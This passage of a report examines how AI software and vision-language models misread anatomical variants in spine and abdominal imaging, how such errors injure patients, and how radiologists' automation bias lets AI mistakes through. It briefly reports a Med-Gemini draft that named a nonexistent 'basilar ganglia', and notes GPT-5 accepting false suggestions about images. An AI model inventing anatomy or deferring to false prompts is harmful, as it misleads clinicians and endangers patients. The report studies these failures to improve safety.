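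VERIDAH also depends on the program that locates the vertebrae. If that program misses one, the labels of all the vertebrae after it could shift. The researchers simulated this by removing one vertebra at random from each test scan and allowing VERIDAH to leave gaps in the sequence. It then labelled about 85% of the spines correctly on both kinds of scan, but only 47% of the lumbar anomalies on CT.

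The test images were cropped to imitate shorter scans. The overall score stayed high, but the system recognised fewer thoracic anomalies when few vertebrae were visible. A surgeon with only a lumbar scan has a similarly limited view. A thirteenth thoracic vertebra above five lumbar ones sits where a reader expects T12, and its shape may be the only clue that it is not T12.

### When experts could choose either name

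CTSpinoPelvic1K, a dataset that Schwing and colleagues published in September 2026, contains 802 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis from a colon cancer screening trial. The scans cover roughly the part of the spine that a lumbar surgeon sees before an operation. The researchers combined existing labels for the spine and pelvis, added labels for the ribs and thigh bones, and included classes for L6, T13 and ribs on lumbar vertebrae.

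The class for lumbar ribs solves a problem similar to the missing L6. If the only labels are ribs 1 to 12, an annotator must either call a lumbar rib "rib 12", which implies that L1 is a thoracic vertebra, or leave the rib out. In the finished dataset, 18 scans have an L6 and 16 have a lumbar rib.

No scan has a vertebra labelled T13 (a thirteenth thoracic vertebra), but some of the 802 people may well have one. The vertebrae can't be counted from the top of the spine in these scans, so a T13 above five lumbar vertebrae could be labelled T12. So although the dataset has a class for T13, it can't be used to measure how well a program recognises one.

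Even a correct count of the lumbar vertebrae can leave it unclear which vertebra is which. A patient with four ordinary lumbar vertebrae might have a rib on L1, an extra thoracic vertebra, or an L5 fused to the sacrum. If a patient has six, the extra one might be a true L6, a T12 that never developed ribs, or an S1 that separated from the sacrum.

Schwing and colleagues show two patients who look the same at the upper end of the lumbar spine. Each has a pair of ribs about 40 mm long above four lumbar vertebrae. Experts labeled these as lumbar ribs on L1 in one patient and as short twelfth ribs on T12 in the other, because the patients differ at the lower end. The first patient has an ordinary border with the sacrum, so the vertebra with the short ribs must be L1 if there are to be five lumbar vertebrae. In the second, the border is transitional, so the fifth lumbar vertebra can be the one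 joined to the sacrum. The experts relied on an expectation of typical anatomy, as a model might.

Rib length does not reliably distinguish thoracic from lumbar vertebrae. Across the dataset, the ribs labelled as lumbar had a median length of 45 mm, compared with 38 mm for short twelfth ribs. Researchers also use different rules to label these vertebrae. In VERIDAH's reference labels, any vertebra with a true rib is thoracic, however short the rib. Liebl and colleagues generally treat a vertebra as lumbar if both of its ribs are shorter than 38 mm. A vertebra with two 30 mm ribs could therefore be T12 in one dataset and L1 in the other, and a program that follows one convention could be marked wrong under the other.

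The shape of the vertebra may be a better guide. Schwing and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to distinguish T12 from L1 by measurements such as height and width, and it correctly classified 97.3% of 1,485 vertebrae. Most of these came from ordinary spines, so the result does not show that shape can identify the vertebra in doubtful cases. The researchers did not test this approach at the border with the sacrum, where they had too few transitional cases.

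They also cite a study by Schinz and colleagues that compared vertebra names with nerve anatomy on 1,242 CT scans. Naming vertebrae by shape matched the nerves in every case, while naming them by counting or by the ribs matched in 92.6% to 97.2% of cases. Nerve anatomy is a useful standard because it doesn't depend on the convention of five lumbar vertebrae, and because surgeons often operate to relieve a nerve.

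### What this means for vision-language models

VERIDAH's results show that scans often contain enough information to identify an enumeration anomaly, and that software can learn to use it from a few hundred examples. Rarity alone therefore doesn't excuse a vision-language model's failure to detect a sixth lumbar vertebra on a scan of the whole spine.

But the results do not show that a vision-language model can do the same. VERIDAH examines a separate 3D block for every vertebra and cannot output an impossible sequence. A vision-language model often receives only a few 2D images and has no rule that keeps the vertebrae in its report in a consistent sequence. It often miscounts even the fingers on a six-fingered hand. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of vision-language models with VERIDAH on the same anomalous spines.

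A vision-language model can write "L6" or describe an unusual vertebra without needing a special class, but its training data may contain few such descriptions. *Preoperative Recognition of Vertebral Number Variations in Adolescent Idiopathic Scoliosis*, a 2026 case series, says that radiology reports greatly underreport variations in the number of vertebrae. A model trained on pairs of scans and reports would then learn from scans of spines with six lumbar vertebrae whose reports do not mention the sixth.

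A hospital could have a purpose-built system label the vertebrae and a vision-language model draft the report. This would probably improve the count, but the draft could repeat any wrong label. That is a realistic concern, given GPT-5's readiness to accept a false suggestion about an ordinary image.

For a scan that shows only the lumbar spine, the draft should also include how the software counted, for example "numbering assumes five lumbar vertebrae". A hospital could check this with whole-spine scans of patients who have 13 thoracic vertebrae, by running the model on each full scan and then on only its lumbar part. The model should find the extra vertebra on the full scan and mark the numbering as uncertain on the lumbar part, so that the surgeon knows to look for an image of the rest of the spine.

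## How missed duplicates and misplaced organs injure patients

A surgeon who doesn't know about a second ureter may cut it, and one who doesn't know that a kidney lies in the pelvis may take it for a tumour. Doctors working without AI have made both mistakes, and the published cases show what could happen if a clinician acted on the same misreading by software. Most of these cases are reports of single patients, which doctors tend to publish because they are unusual, so we can learn little from them about how often such injuries happen.

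### A vein tied off during kidney surgery

The inferior vena cava is the large vein that returns blood from the legs and abdomen to the heart. It normally runs up the right side of the spine. Some people have a second one on the left, which usually drains into the vein from the left kidney. Estimates of how many people have it range from 0.2% to 3%, and it rarely causes symptoms.

*The iatrogenic injury of double vena cava due to misdiagnosis* (Mao, Zhu and Zhang, 2015) describes a 63-year-old man with tumours in his left kidney and bladder. His CT scan also showed a second vena cava on the left, which carried the blood from his left leg, but neither the radiologists nor the surgeons recognised it. While removing the kidney, the surgeons found this vein, 1.3 cm wide, running into the kidney's own vein. They mistook it for an enlarged vein from the testicle and tied it off.

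The surgeons then moved on to the bladder, which exposed the veins of the pelvis. They noticed that the vein from the left leg was swollen, followed it upwards and found that it did not join the vein from the right leg in the usual place. They sewed the cut end to the right vena cava and gave the patient drugs to prevent clots. He went home 14 days later with no pain or swelling in the leg. If he had needed only the kidney operation, the surgeons would probably not have seen the swollen vein.

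### From a variant to an injury

A wrong AI draft could lead to the same injury, but only if five things happen. The patient has a variant (V), the software gets it wrong (W), the clinician accepts the error (A), a decision depends on the anatomy (D), and the decision injures the patient (I). The probability of all five is

P(injury by this route) = P(V) × P(W | V) × P(A | V, W) × P(D | V, W, A) × P(I | V, W, A, D)

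where the vertical bar means "given that". The table works through an example for a million people who have an abdominal CT scan. Only the frequency of horseshoe kidney comes from published data, and the other probabilities are illustrative.

| Step | Probability | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a horseshoe kidney | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| The draft describes two separate kidneys | 50% | 1,000 |
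| The radiologist signs the draft uncorrected | 20% | 200 |
| A decision depends on the shape of the kidney | 5% | 10 |
| The decision injures the patient | 10% | 1 |

With these numbers, 1,000 wrong drafts lead to one injury. Most of the other patients never need treatment near the kidneys, so the error does not affect them.

If all the patients are about to have kidney surgery, the estimate rises from one injury per million patients to 33, with the other numbers unchanged. This is because a decision then depends on the anatomy in every case, and the variant is more common, at about 1 in 304 urology patients. However, surgeons often look at the scan themselves before operating. If that reduced the share of errors accepted from 20% to 5%, injuries would fall to about eight per million.

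Each probability applies only to the patients who remain after the previous step, so a hospital can't simply multiply averages from separate studies. For example, radiologists might correct 80% of all wrong drafts but far fewer of those about horseshoe kidneys, because a bridge that is hard for software to detect may also be hard for a person to see. The hospital needs separate evidence of how often clinicians accept wrong output.

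Some of these injuries would also happen without the software. *The prevalence of anatomical variants of the coeliac trunk and renal arteries* notes that trainee radiologists at one South African hospital often leave variants of these arteries out of their CT reports. *Anatomical Ignorance Resulting in Iatrogenic Causes of Human Morbidity* cites two analyses in which difficult or abnormal anatomy contributed to 13% and 25% of surgical malpractice claims. These are shares of claims, not operations, and "difficult" anatomy can include more than variants, but the figures suggest that surgeons already have trouble with unusual anatomy. To find out how many injuries the software adds, a hospital would have to compare injuries with and without it.

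### Veins that look like lymph nodes

On a single CT slice, a vein running up the body and an enlarged lymph node can both appear as a small grey circle. A radiologist can usually distinguish them by scrolling, because the vein continues from slice to slice and the node ends. *Marsupial vena cava mimicking lymph node enlargement on tomography* (Reis, Rocha et al., 2018) describes a man whose vena cava took an unusual course and resembled an enlarged node. Views in other planes, and images taken at other times after the contrast injection, helped to identify it. A model that receives only one slice lacks the neighbouring slices as well as these other images.

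Telling an unusual vein from a cancerous lymph node matters most in cancer care, because cancer in the lymph nodes usually calls for more treatment. Thissen, Porres and colleagues (2014), in *Vascular anomalies in patients undergoing retroperitoneal lymph node dissection*, reviewed 245 men who had lymph nodes removed for testicular cancer. In two men, doctors had mistaken an unusual vein for cancer in the nodes. Thissen and colleagues warn particularly about a left kidney vein that passes behind the aorta, the body's main artery, instead of in front of it. Ten of the men had this variant.

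*Retroaortic left renal vein in testicular cancer patient* (Moul, Maggio and colleagues, 1992) describes a single case in which the same variant misled doctors. A CT scan of a 20-year-old man seemed to show enlarged nodes near his left kidney, and he received four cycles of chemotherapy. The supposed nodes did not shrink, which was a possible sign of the mistake, but a tumour that resists chemotherapy may not shrink either. Doctors discovered that the mass was a vein only when they operated. A second vena cava can cause the same confusion, and Mao and colleagues cite patients who had unnecessary surgery because doctors mistook theirs for spreading testicular cancer.

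Surgeons who know about the second vena cava can plan around it. *Retroperitoneal lymph node dissection for testicular cancer* (Yamaguchi, Negoro and colleagues, 2021) describes another single case, in which surgeons used 3D images to study a patient's two venae cavae before removing lymph nodes. They extended the operation further to the right than usual, because lymph may drain differently in such patients, and completed it safely. Cheung and Wong (2020) warn in *Duplicated Inferior Vena Cava in a Patient With Ampullary Adenocarcinoma* that surgeons who overlook the variant may leave nodes behind or cause life-threatening bleeding.

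A missed second vena cava can also make a vena cava filter less effective. The filter is a small metal device that catches blood clots on their way from the legs to the lungs. If a doctor places a filter only in the right vena cava, below where the left one joins it, clots from the left leg can bypass the filter. *Imaging of inferior vena cava normal variants, anomalies and pathologies, Part 1*, a 2023 review, recommends checking earlier scans before placing a filter. If there are none, doctors can inject contrast through the vein from the left leg to look for a second vena cava. Otherwise, they may discover it only after another clot reaches the lungs despite the filter.

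### A second ureter

When one kidney has two ureters, they may join on the way down or reach the bladder separately. *Incomplete bilateral duplication of the ureters identified during cytoreductive surgery* cites a series of 51,880 autopsies in which 0.66% of people had a duplicated ureter. Most people with a duplicated ureter need no treatment for it. A model that misreads this anatomy will probably report a single ureter on that side, as the models usually did on AdversarialAnatomyBench.

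Missing a duplicate ureter matters when a surgeon operates near the bladder, womb or bowel. Surgeons locate the ureters to avoid cutting them, but a surgeon who expects one on each side has little reason to look for another. There appears to be no case series on how often this leads to injury. *Transection of Duplex Ureter During Vaginal Hysterectomy* describes one patient whose surgeons cut an extra ureter while removing her womb. They noticed because the ureter contained pus. The ureter was not working, so she did not need open abdominal surgery to repair it. If surgeons cut a working ureter without noticing, urine can leak into the abdomen.

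A missed duplicate ureter could also lead to incomplete treatment. If a urologist puts a stent (a thin tube that keeps a ureter open) into only one of the pair, the other could remain blocked. Continuing pain or a swollen kidney on the next scan would be a reason to look again.

A routine bladder catheter can injure a patient with unusual anatomy. *Ureteric Injury From an Indwelling Catheter* (Sklar, 2026) describes a single case, a woman in labour who passed very little urine after receiving a catheter. A CT scan after her caesarean section showed that the catheter had ruptured a duplicated ureter. Nobody knew about the duplication beforehand, so the case shows the danger of the anatomy itself rather than of a misread scan.

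Sometimes a scan does not show a variant clearly enough for anyone to find it. In *Double trouble*, a 2026 case report, surgeons discovered a duplicated ureter during bowel surgery with a fluorescent dye. Two senior radiologists then re-examined the patient's earlier CT scans and still could not see it. A hospital that counts such a case as a software error would blame the model for a limit of the scan, though the surgeon faces the same danger whether the model or the scan is at fault.

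### Kidneys in the pelvis and joined kidneys

A kidney starts to form in the pelvis before birth and normally moves up to the lower back. One stays in the pelvis in about 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 3,000 people, according to autopsy figures in *Avoiding the Pitfall*. A doctor can mistake a kidney there for a tumour.

In 2016, a surgeon in Florida opened a 51-year-old woman's abdomen so that two colleagues could operate on her back. He saw a mass in her pelvis, presumed it was cancer and removed it. A pathologist later identified it as a healthy kidney. Global News reports that her earlier MRI scans showed the pelvic kidney. The surgeon's lawyer blamed the hospital for not telling the surgeon about it, according to the Associated Press article *Surgeon removes healthy kidney he thought was tumor*. An AI-drafted scan report that described two kidneys in their usual places would make this kind of mistake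 more likely.

The injury is much worse if the pelvic kidney is the patient's only one. Goyal, Goel and Goel (2021), in *Misdiagnosed Solitary Crossed Ectopic Kidney with Ureteropelvic Junction Obstruction Complicating Pregnancy*, describe a woman who was 24 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain. An ultrasound showed what looked like a twisted ovarian cyst. The operator also noted that the kidneys might not be in their usual places, but could not find them. Surgeons cut out part of the "cyst", which was probably part of her only kidney's drainage system. She stopped passing urine and went into early labour, and the baby was stillborn. Doctors at another hospital drained the kidney and later repaired the damage, and her kidney function was normal eight years afterwards.

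*Solitary pelvic kidney encountered during laparoscopic colectomy* describes a near miss in which surgeons operating on a patient's bowel found his only kidney in his pelvis. The warning sign was that his kidneys had not appeared where they should, and an ultrasound scan had also failed to show either one clearly. His doctors assumed that the kidneys had shrunk because he had chronic kidney disease. If a model writes "both kidneys appear normal" by default, doctors lose this warning, so a hospital should check what a model writes when a kidney is missing from its usual place.

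The extra arteries of a horseshoe kidney can cause life-threatening bleeding if a surgeon does not expect them, according to *Evaluation of Renal Artery Variations in Horseshoe Kidneys with Computed Tomography*. They also complicate the repair of an aneurysm, a bulge in the aorta that can burst. Doctors often repair one by lining the aorta with a fabric-covered tube, which can block any kidney artery that starts in the lined section. In a series cited by the study, half of the horseshoe kidney patients who had this repair lost small areas of kidney tissue.

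*Symptomatic abdominal aortic aneurysm in a patient with a horseshoe kidney*, a single case report, shows how surgeons can preserve kidney function. Two of the patient's four kidney arteries came from the aneurysm. The surgeons replaced the damaged section of the aorta with a graft in an open operation and attached both arteries to it, and his kidneys continued to work normally. Such cases are rare, making up about 0.12% of aneurysm repairs. Because a horseshoe kidney lies across the front of the aorta, surgeons doing an open repair would see it even if the scan report missed it, but by then they may not have the right plan or equipment.

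### Appendicitis on the left

The appendix is normally on the lower right of the abdomen. In situs inversus it is on the left, so appendicitis can look like diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall that often causes pain on the left. *Clinical Images. An unusual case of appendicitis* (Perera and Hennessy, 2010) describes a 46-year-old man whose doctors mistook his appendicitis for diverticulitis until they looked again at his X-rays. Doctors often treat diverticulitis with antibiotics alone, so this mistake can delay surgery, and an inflamed appendix can burst if surgery comes too late.

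The largest body of evidence is *Left-sided appendicitis* (Akbulut, Ulku and colleagues, 2010), a review of 95 published cases. Sixty-six of the patients had situs inversus, and most of the others had bowels that had not rotated normally before birth. Fourteen patients already knew about their unusual anatomy. The review gives the time of diagnosis for 73 others, of whom 24 (33%) were diagnosed only during or after surgery. But the cases go back to 1893, and a modern CT scan would probably have revealed many of them earlier.

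Fourteen of the 95 patients felt the pain on the lower right instead of the left, possibly because their nerves were not reversed along with their organs. A surgeon could then cut on the right and find no appendix there. Akbulut and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

A chest X-ray can also reveal the reversal, because it shows the heart pointing to the right. In the new case that Akbulut and colleagues add to their review, this finding and an ultrasound scan led the surgeons to cut on the correct side. A report that wrongly placed the heart on the left would remove one of these clues. *Laparoscopic appendectomy in an adult patient with situs inversus totalis* (Hoang, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) explains that keyhole surgery is harder even when surgeons know about the reversal, because the anatomy is mirrored.

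### Harm from false alarms

Software can also report a variant that the patient does not have. This error may lead to another scan, with more radiation or contrast dye, or delay an operation while doctors check the finding. During surgery, a surgeon could search for a second ureter that does not exist. The most dangerous false alarm might be mistaking an enlarged lymph node for a second vena cava, because doctors could then leave a cancer untreated.

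There appear to be no published counts of these injuries. *Incidentalomas Among Healthy Nephrology Fellow Volunteers at POCUS Workshops* describes the closest case, which was harmless. A young kidney doctor volunteered for an ultrasound demonstration, and the person scanning him could not find his right kidney. The class heard that it was absent, but a further examination eventually showed it in his pelvis.

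The harm chain helps show when false alarms are worth accepting. Suppose, in the earlier example, that a hospital adds an alarm for horseshoe kidney with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Per million ordinary abdominal scans, the alarm would go off falsely for about 9,980 people with separate kidneys and prevent at most one injury. Per million patients about to have kidney surgery, it would give nearly as many false alarms but could prevent up to 33 injuries. At best, that is about 300 false alarms per injury prevented among surgical patients, compared with about 10,000 for ordinary scans.

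Most false alarms would take little time if a radiologist could dismiss them by looking at the lower ends of the kidneys on the existing scan. At one minute each, 9,980 false alarms would take about 166 hours to review. The burden would be much greater if many patients needed another scan.

### Which errors matter most

No study appears to rank these misreadings by the harm they cause. The table ranks them provisionally, from most to least severe, by the worst plausible injury for each decision.

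| Decision at hand | Variant to look for | Injury if the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a mass from the pelvis | Pelvic kidney, especially an only kidney | Loss of a kidney, or of all kidney function |
| Operating on the aorta or a kidney | Horseshoe kidney, second vena cava | Severe bleeding, a blocked vein or loss of kidney tissue |
| Placing a filter in the vena cava | Second vena cava | A clot in the lungs |
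| Deciding whether cancer has spread | Second vena cava, kidney vein behind the aorta | Unnecessary chemotherapy or surgery |
| Treating sudden abdominal pain | Situs inversus | Delayed treatment or a cut on the wrong side |
| Removing the womb or part of the bowel | Duplicated ureter | A cut ureter |
| Checking a known fatty liver | Any of these | Usually none |

A hospital that wants to prevent the most injuries also has to consider how common each variant is. A duplicated ureter is about 66 times as common as situs inversus, so missing one could cause more injuries in total even if each injury is less severe. The harm also depends on when someone notices the error. A surgeon can repair a cut ureter during the same operation, but cannot easily restore a kidney that a pathologist identifies only after its removal.

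A report can also be used later for a different decision. Missing a pelvic kidney in a woman with a fatty liver may do no harm that year, but a surgeon may later rely on the report to plan a hysterectomy and injure the kidney. A hospital that tracks patients only in the weeks after each scan would miss this kind of injury.

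## Whether radiologists catch the software's mistakes

Having a radiologist review and sign an AI draft makes the software safe only if the radiologist notices its mistakes. The harm chain used an invented figure of 20% for the chance that a radiologist signs a wrong draft about a horseshoe kidney. Nobody appears to have measured the real figure for any anatomical variant, but researchers have tested how doctors respond to wrong AI output about other findings.

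### Experiments with wrong AI output

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment with the largest drop in accuracy, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

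Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. This experiment probably overstates the bias's effect, because the 80% comes from mammograms read with a correct suggestion rather than mammograms read unaided. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But a tool that errs mainly on rare anatomy could mislead radiologists more in one respect, because they would see it get ordinary cases right every day.

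In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, with and without real detection software, at least four weeks apart. The software had raised false alarms in half of the scans, each time marking harmless anatomy, such as a loop in an artery, as a possible aneurysm (a bulge that can burst). Without the software, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm there in 19 of 30 readings, compared with only 7 with it. With the software, they also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9.

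The three most experienced readers, all specialists in brain imaging, were certain in 19 of 30 readings both times. The software also helped the least experienced readers, who found every aneurysm with it and only 69% without it. However, each group had only three readers, and the instructions told everyone to look at the software's marks first. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up on a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

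Those errors were false alarms, whereas leaving a second ureter out of a draft is an omission. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested both kinds of error in *Automation bias in action*, with ten readers from the UK's National Health Service breast screening programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. The results appeared in July 2026 and are reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the software failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. In another 14, where it marked something harmless, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

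These experienced readers handled false marks well but missed more cancers when the software marked nothing. A draft that describes two normal kidneys is more like a missing mark than a false one, since it gives the radiologist no reason to look again. The study was small, and Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that it covered one company's software and that the readers had little experience working with AI.

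An earlier eye-tracking study suggests how such omissions might happen. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the software marks the right place, but if it marks the wrong place or nothing at all, the radiologist may spend less time looking at the abnormality.

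### When the AI output is a draft report

The experiments above used ratings or marks on images. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that a draft report could be more persuasive because it is fluent, but the review found no study that tested this directly.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a small pilot study, found that three readers were about as accurate when editing simulated AI drafts as when editing a standard template, even though some of the drafts contained deliberate errors. They also worked faster with the drafts. With only about 30 reports in each group, however, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors. The researchers call for a large trial with real AI drafts.

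Radiologists who are looking for errors can find many of them. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists checked reports into which the researchers had inserted errors. They recorded an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two inserted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. The average of 4.2 suggests that they missed some errors, even though finding errors was their only task. In a hospital, a radiologist also has to interpret the scan and finish the day's other cases.

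### Accessory bones and growth plates

Software can also mistake unusual anatomy for an injury. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared fracture-detection software with radiologists' reports on 2,317 trauma examinations at one centre. The two disagreed in 326 cases, most often over difficult features such as changes after surgery and anatomical variants. The variants included accessory bones, small extra bones that some people have near a joint.

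One patient, a 44-year-old man, had a swollen ankle after kicking a stone. His X-ray showed an accessory bone called an os subfibulare, which the software marked as a fracture. The bone was right beside the swelling, so a doctor in a hurry could easily have accepted the finding.

Gurabi and colleagues do not say how many of the 326 disagreements between the software and the radiologist involved anatomical variants. In 228 of them, there was a real fracture that only one of the two had found, so mistaking an accessory bone for a fracture can explain at most the other 98.

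The radiologists found 89.1% of the fractures in the first part of the study, when they had no access to the software, and 89.9% in the second part, when they could consult it. The difference could be chance. In the second part, they still missed 57 fractures that the software detected. The researchers did not record who consulted the software, so we can't tell whether the radiologists dismissed those 57 findings or never saw them.

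A reviewer is most useful if people and software make different mistakes. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that their software, which looked for hip fractures in children under eight, tended to flag normal structures, while people tended to miss faint fractures. Some of the software's false alarms were growth plates, the bands of cartilage where bones grow, which can look like fracture lines on an X-ray. Growth plates are normal at that age and are not variants, but the software made a similar mistake with the accessory bone.

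Their own counts support this only weakly. Five doctors read the same 82 X-rays without the software's help:

| Reader | False alarms on 56 X-rays without a fracture | Misses on 26 X-rays with a fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 5 |
| Two senior radiologists | 5 and 8 | 3 and 4 |
| Three less experienced doctors | 13 to 15 | 7 to 9 |

The software raised five false alarms, and no doctor raised fewer. Many of the doctors' false alarms also came from normal features of growing bone. Most of the fractures that the software and the doctors missed were faint. The less experienced doctors improved when they could see the software's output, each raising 9 or 10 false alarms and missing 4 to 6 fractures. These totals don't show whether they accepted the software's false alarms.

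### The "basilar ganglia" in Google's paper

In May 2024, Google presented a family of medical models called Med-Gemini in *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini*. As an example of a correct report on an abnormal scan, the paper shows a model's text about a head CT, which includes the finding "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died because it lost its blood supply. The brain has basal ganglia, which help control movement, and a basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem, but it has no basilar ganglia. In the next sentence, the model wrote that no infarction was visible, though this could have meant no recent one.

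One radiologist graded the 92 head CT reports in the study. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, according to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). None of them caught the error. Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed it and told Google.

Google then changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post about the models without announcing the correction. After Moore criticised this publicly, the company restored the original word and explained in a caption that "basilar" is a common mis-transcription of "basal", which the model had learned from its training data, and that the meaning of the report was unchanged. Google also called the error a misspelling. A spokesperson told The Verge that the model had used the wrong term for a real abnormality that had gone unnoticed. The paper still contained the error when The Verge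 published its article.

Google's explanation is plausible, since many doctors would guess that the model meant the basal ganglia. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that he thought a hallucination was much more likely than a typo. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* records the case. It can't be used to estimate how often radiologists miss errors in clinical drafts, because it involved no patient and the reviewers were checking a research paper rather than deciding on treatment. It does show that many qualified people can overlook a body part that does not exist. A false report of "two normal kidneys" would be harder to catch, because the phrase looks correct until someone checks the scan.

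### Why the two error rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose the software is wrong in 70% of patients with a variant, and radiologists reading without it miss 10% of variants. If the draft had no influence on the radiologist and the two made their mistakes independently, we could multiply these figures and conclude that 7% of variants will get past both. Without those two conditions, the calculation isn't valid.

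A draft can influence the radiologist in either direction. In this illustration, radiologists miss 30% of variants after a wrong draft and 2% after a right one. The share that the pair misses is then

(share of wrong drafts × miss rate after a wrong draft) + (share of right drafts × miss rate after a right draft)

= (0.70 × 0.30) + (0.30 × 0.02) = 0.216

or 21.6%. This is three times the 7% estimate and more than twice the 10% that radiologists would miss on their own. With the same two miss rates, the result depends on how often the software is wrong about variants:

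| Software wrong about variants | Variants that the pair misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8% |
| 29% | 10.1% |
| 70% | 21.6% |
| 96% | 28.9% |

The software therefore helps these patients only if it is wrong in fewer than about 29% of variant cases. If it is wrong more often, a hospital might not notice the harm in its overall results, because the software could also improve the reports of the many patients with typical anatomy.

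Multiplying the average error rates of the software and radiologists would still be wrong if the software's draft had no influence on radiologists, because some variants are hard for everyone to see. Suppose that half of the variants are hard to see, and that the software gets 90% of these wrong and radiologists miss 18%. For the other half, the software gets 50% wrong and radiologists miss 2%. The averages are still 70% and 10%, but both would fail in 8.6% of cases, rather than the 7% found by multiplying the averages.

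There is some evidence that people and software fail on the same cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, doctors who could not see the software's wrong diagnosis gave the same one in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). When they could see it, they gave it in 29 of 51 (57%), but the difference could be due to chance. In the study by Taib and colleagues, unaided readers had a specificity of only 21% on the mammograms that caused the software's false alarms.

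### Safeguards for the person reading the scan

No trials appear to have tested reader safeguards on anatomical variants, so the evidence again comes from studies of other imaging findings. The best-supported safeguard is for radiologists to read the scan before they see the AI output. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study, participants interpreted X-rays and then saw the software's decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

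If the averages for all participants applied to variants and the software was wrong about 70% of them, the gain (4.0 points) would slightly exceed the loss (3.4 points). Reading first therefore seems to limit the harm, but does not remove it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* tested radiology residents in 2026, some of whom changed their first rating because they trusted the software more than their own judgement.

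AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a proposal for radiologists to write down their own impression before they see the AI output. This uses up some of the time that a draft saves. The system in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, for example, produces a draft in about three seconds, which radiologists paste into their own software and edit. A hospital could limit the written impression to a few items, such as the number and location of the kidneys, and reveal the draft once the radiologist has recorded them.

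Less evidence supports requiring radiologists to check count, side and position. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes the nearest test, in which eight readers interpreted 35 chest X-rays. They were more accurate when they used a structured template together with AI, so the template alone may not explain the improvement. EMJ also warns that rigid templates can draw a radiologist's attention away from the image. If the software fills in "two kidneys" beforehand, radiologists may confirm it without counting.

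A correct answer on the checklist would not guarantee a correct decision either. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast-imaging simulation, radiology residents received some wrong risk estimates. When they had rated the images correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate 19.4% of the time.

Software can check a finished report for some left/right errors. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 50 possible left/right errors that trained models had flagged, and both agreed with 30 of the flags. But a program that reads only the text can't find an error that is consistent throughout the report, such as placing every organ on its usual side in a patient with situs inversus.

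Highlighting the evidence on the image seems to help little. In an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with systematically biased AI predictions and 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the false alarms were highlights on the image, and they still misled the least experienced readers.

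Highlights are even less useful for omissions, because software can't mark a second ureter it hasn't detected. A hospital could instead ask for evidence of normal findings, though nobody seems to have tested this. For example, a draft report that describes two separate kidneys could include the slices through their lower ends, where the bridge of a horseshoe kidney would usually be visible.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output. This would help only if the probability was lower when the software was wrong, and the models that Mayer and colleagues tested seldom even answered "Unsure".

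A second reader catches some errors but misses many. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by AI or by another radiologist, and could see the first reader's marks. They removed 193 of 394 false alarms and recovered 20 of 52 missed cancers, but dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found.

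These radiologists' odds of reaching the correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after an equally accurate human one, mainly because they corrected more of the software's false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or software (19.1% compared with 13.6%). This result is a reasonable argument for labelling AI drafts clearly, although one of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

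A second reader would probably catch more omissions without seeing the draft or the first reader's conclusions. Two independent readings of every scan would be expensive, so a hospital could reserve them for patients about to have surgery near the kidneys, ureters or spine. The surgeon could often be the second reader.

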